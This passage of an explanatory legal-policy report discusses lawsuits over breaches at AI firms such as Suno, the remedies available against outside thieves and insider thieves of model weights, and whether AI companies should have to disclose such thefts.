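Suno faces a similar suit, filed in Massachusetts on 24 July 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno faces proposed class action lawsuit over data breach* reports that the suit seeks damages, better security and at least ten years of credit monitoring for customers. The plaintiff complains in particular that users learned of the breach from the news. Suno said it was reviewing the complaint and had quickly contained the incident. These suits and those against Mercor don't appear to have produced a public judgment on whether an AI company must compensate people for a theft.

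The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not by itself enough to claim damages in a federal court. Judges disagree about how this applies to stolen data. Some accept the time and money people spend protecting themselves as harm, while others want evidence that somebody has misused the data. When Uber wrote to its drivers, it said it knew of no misuse.

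It can also be hard to prove that a particular breach led to a fraud. About 24 percent of the email addresses in the Suno data had already appeared in earlier breaches, so a fraudster who contacts one of those people may have found the address elsewhere.

California's privacy law lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a financial loss, if a business's poor security allowed thieves to take certain unencrypted data, such as driver's licence numbers. Ordinary chats usually aren't covered. If 2,000 Californians qualified, their claims would total roughly $200,000 to $1.6 million.

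European courts are more open to claims for distress. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, though the person has to prove it. In a 2024 case about data taken from Facebook, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for simply losing control of one's data. That is a small sum for someone whose debts are now public, but paying it to all 3,000 users of the Dutch app would cost the company the €300,000 in the example.

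### What the law offers against the thieves

#### Thieves nobody can find

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, code and training methods can all qualify. A company that left its weights in an unprotected folder might therefore have no trade secret claim if someone stole them.

In the United States, a company can sue unnamed defendants and ask the court to order email or hosting companies to hand over records that might identify them. It can also ask for an order to take the files down. Neither helps much against a gang that uses false names and servers in countries that ignore American courts.

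Trade-secret law is more useful against buyers. Anyone who acquires a secret is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that it was stolen. A buyer will find it harder to claim ignorance if the company has told its competitors about the theft, so keeping the theft quiet can weaken the company's legal position.

Once a secret has spread widely, the company can still pursue the thief, but it may have no trade-secret claim against people who innocently download the file. Copyright also protects source code, even after publication. Whether it protects weights is uncertain, because copyright generally protects human authorship and a training process produced the numbers.

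Even when hackers or extortionists are convicted, their victims rarely recover the cost of the damage. Hacking and extortion are serious crimes, and police sometimes find suspects, as the arrests of the alleged TeamPCP members show.

#### An insider the company can find

A company that identifies a thief among its own staff has much better options. It can sue him for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets, and ask a court to order him to return the files and not use them in a new job. In the United States he can also face up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets for commercial gain, although Linwei Ding was sentenced to less than a year.

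The American anti-hacking law is of limited use against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break it merely by misusing information he was allowed to access. An engineer with permission to copy the weights might therefore be guilty of theft but not of hacking. Restricted interfaces may help here too, because an engineer who bypasses one has entered a part of the system that was closed to him.

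Even a developer that wins completely in court may recover little. An engineer with $2 million in savings can't repay the $100 million a model cost, and a support agent who earns $5,000 a year can pay almost nothing. The agent's accomplices outside the company probably have most of the money, but again nobody can find them.

American trade-secret law also protects whistleblowers. Someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, isn't liable for doing so.

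### Should companies have to disclose more?

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. He didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in July 2024 that executives had told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and that they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

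Nothing in the report suggests that this silence was illegal. The same theft would probably stay secret under today's American AI laws, because it involved neither weights nor an injury. In Europe, NIS2 might now require the developer to report the theft confidentially if it qualifies as a cloud company, because under its rules the theft of such a company's trade secrets counts as a significant incident.

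Under present American law, a company may have to notify 500 people whose licence numbers were stolen, but may not have to tell anyone about the theft of a frontier model. Stricter rules for personal data make sense because the people affected didn't choose the company's security and can't protect themselves unless someone warns them, while a company that loses its own code mostly harms itself. That argument is weaker when the code contains flaws that thieves can use against customers. It doesn't hold for the weights of a dangerous model, because the people at risk may have no connection with the developer.

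#### The case for disclosure

A prompt warning lets other companies look for the same attackers. For example, the Trivy and LiteLLM teams published notices telling thousands of users which versions to remove and which secrets to replace. Disclosure also lets customers compare suppliers on their records rather than their promises. It would also give researchers a count of incidents, because they now know mostly about the cases that criminals advertised.

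Companies can't judge neutrally whether to disclose a breach, because it may reveal something else they would rather hide. The code stolen from Suno listed music the company had collected from YouTube and other services, including 2,013,545 clips in one file. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* reports that this supports a claim by record labels that are suing Suno for up to $150,000 per infringed work. Suno had already told the court that it trained on essentially all the music of reasonable quality on the open internet, so the leak added detail to a known practice. There is no evidence that Suno kept quiet because of the lawsuit, but a company in its position has a reason to do so, whatever its users need.

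#### The case for confidentiality

An early announcement can alert thieves that the company has noticed them and reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. First estimates are often wrong, as they were at Fireworks, so a company that must publish within days may alarm people unnecessarily or reassure them too soon. If notices become very common, people may stop reading them.

Publicity can also help extortionists. In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. But a gang can't demand money to keep a breach quiet if the victim has already announced it.

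Most of these objections concern what a company tells the public in the first few days. They are much weaker against a confidential report to a government office that can protect it. The best compromise is probably to require such a report within days whenever someone has copied a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The company would then have to publish an account once it had fixed the weakness. In the meantime, the office could pass technical warnings to other developers. Thieves would target the office too, since its files would describe how others had got in, so the reports should leave out details the office doesn't need.

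California and New York already keep incident reports confidential and will publish anonymous yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company a summary describes. If a summary lists no stolen weights, some may still have been stolen, because a developer doesn't have to report a theft if it knows of nobody who was hurt.
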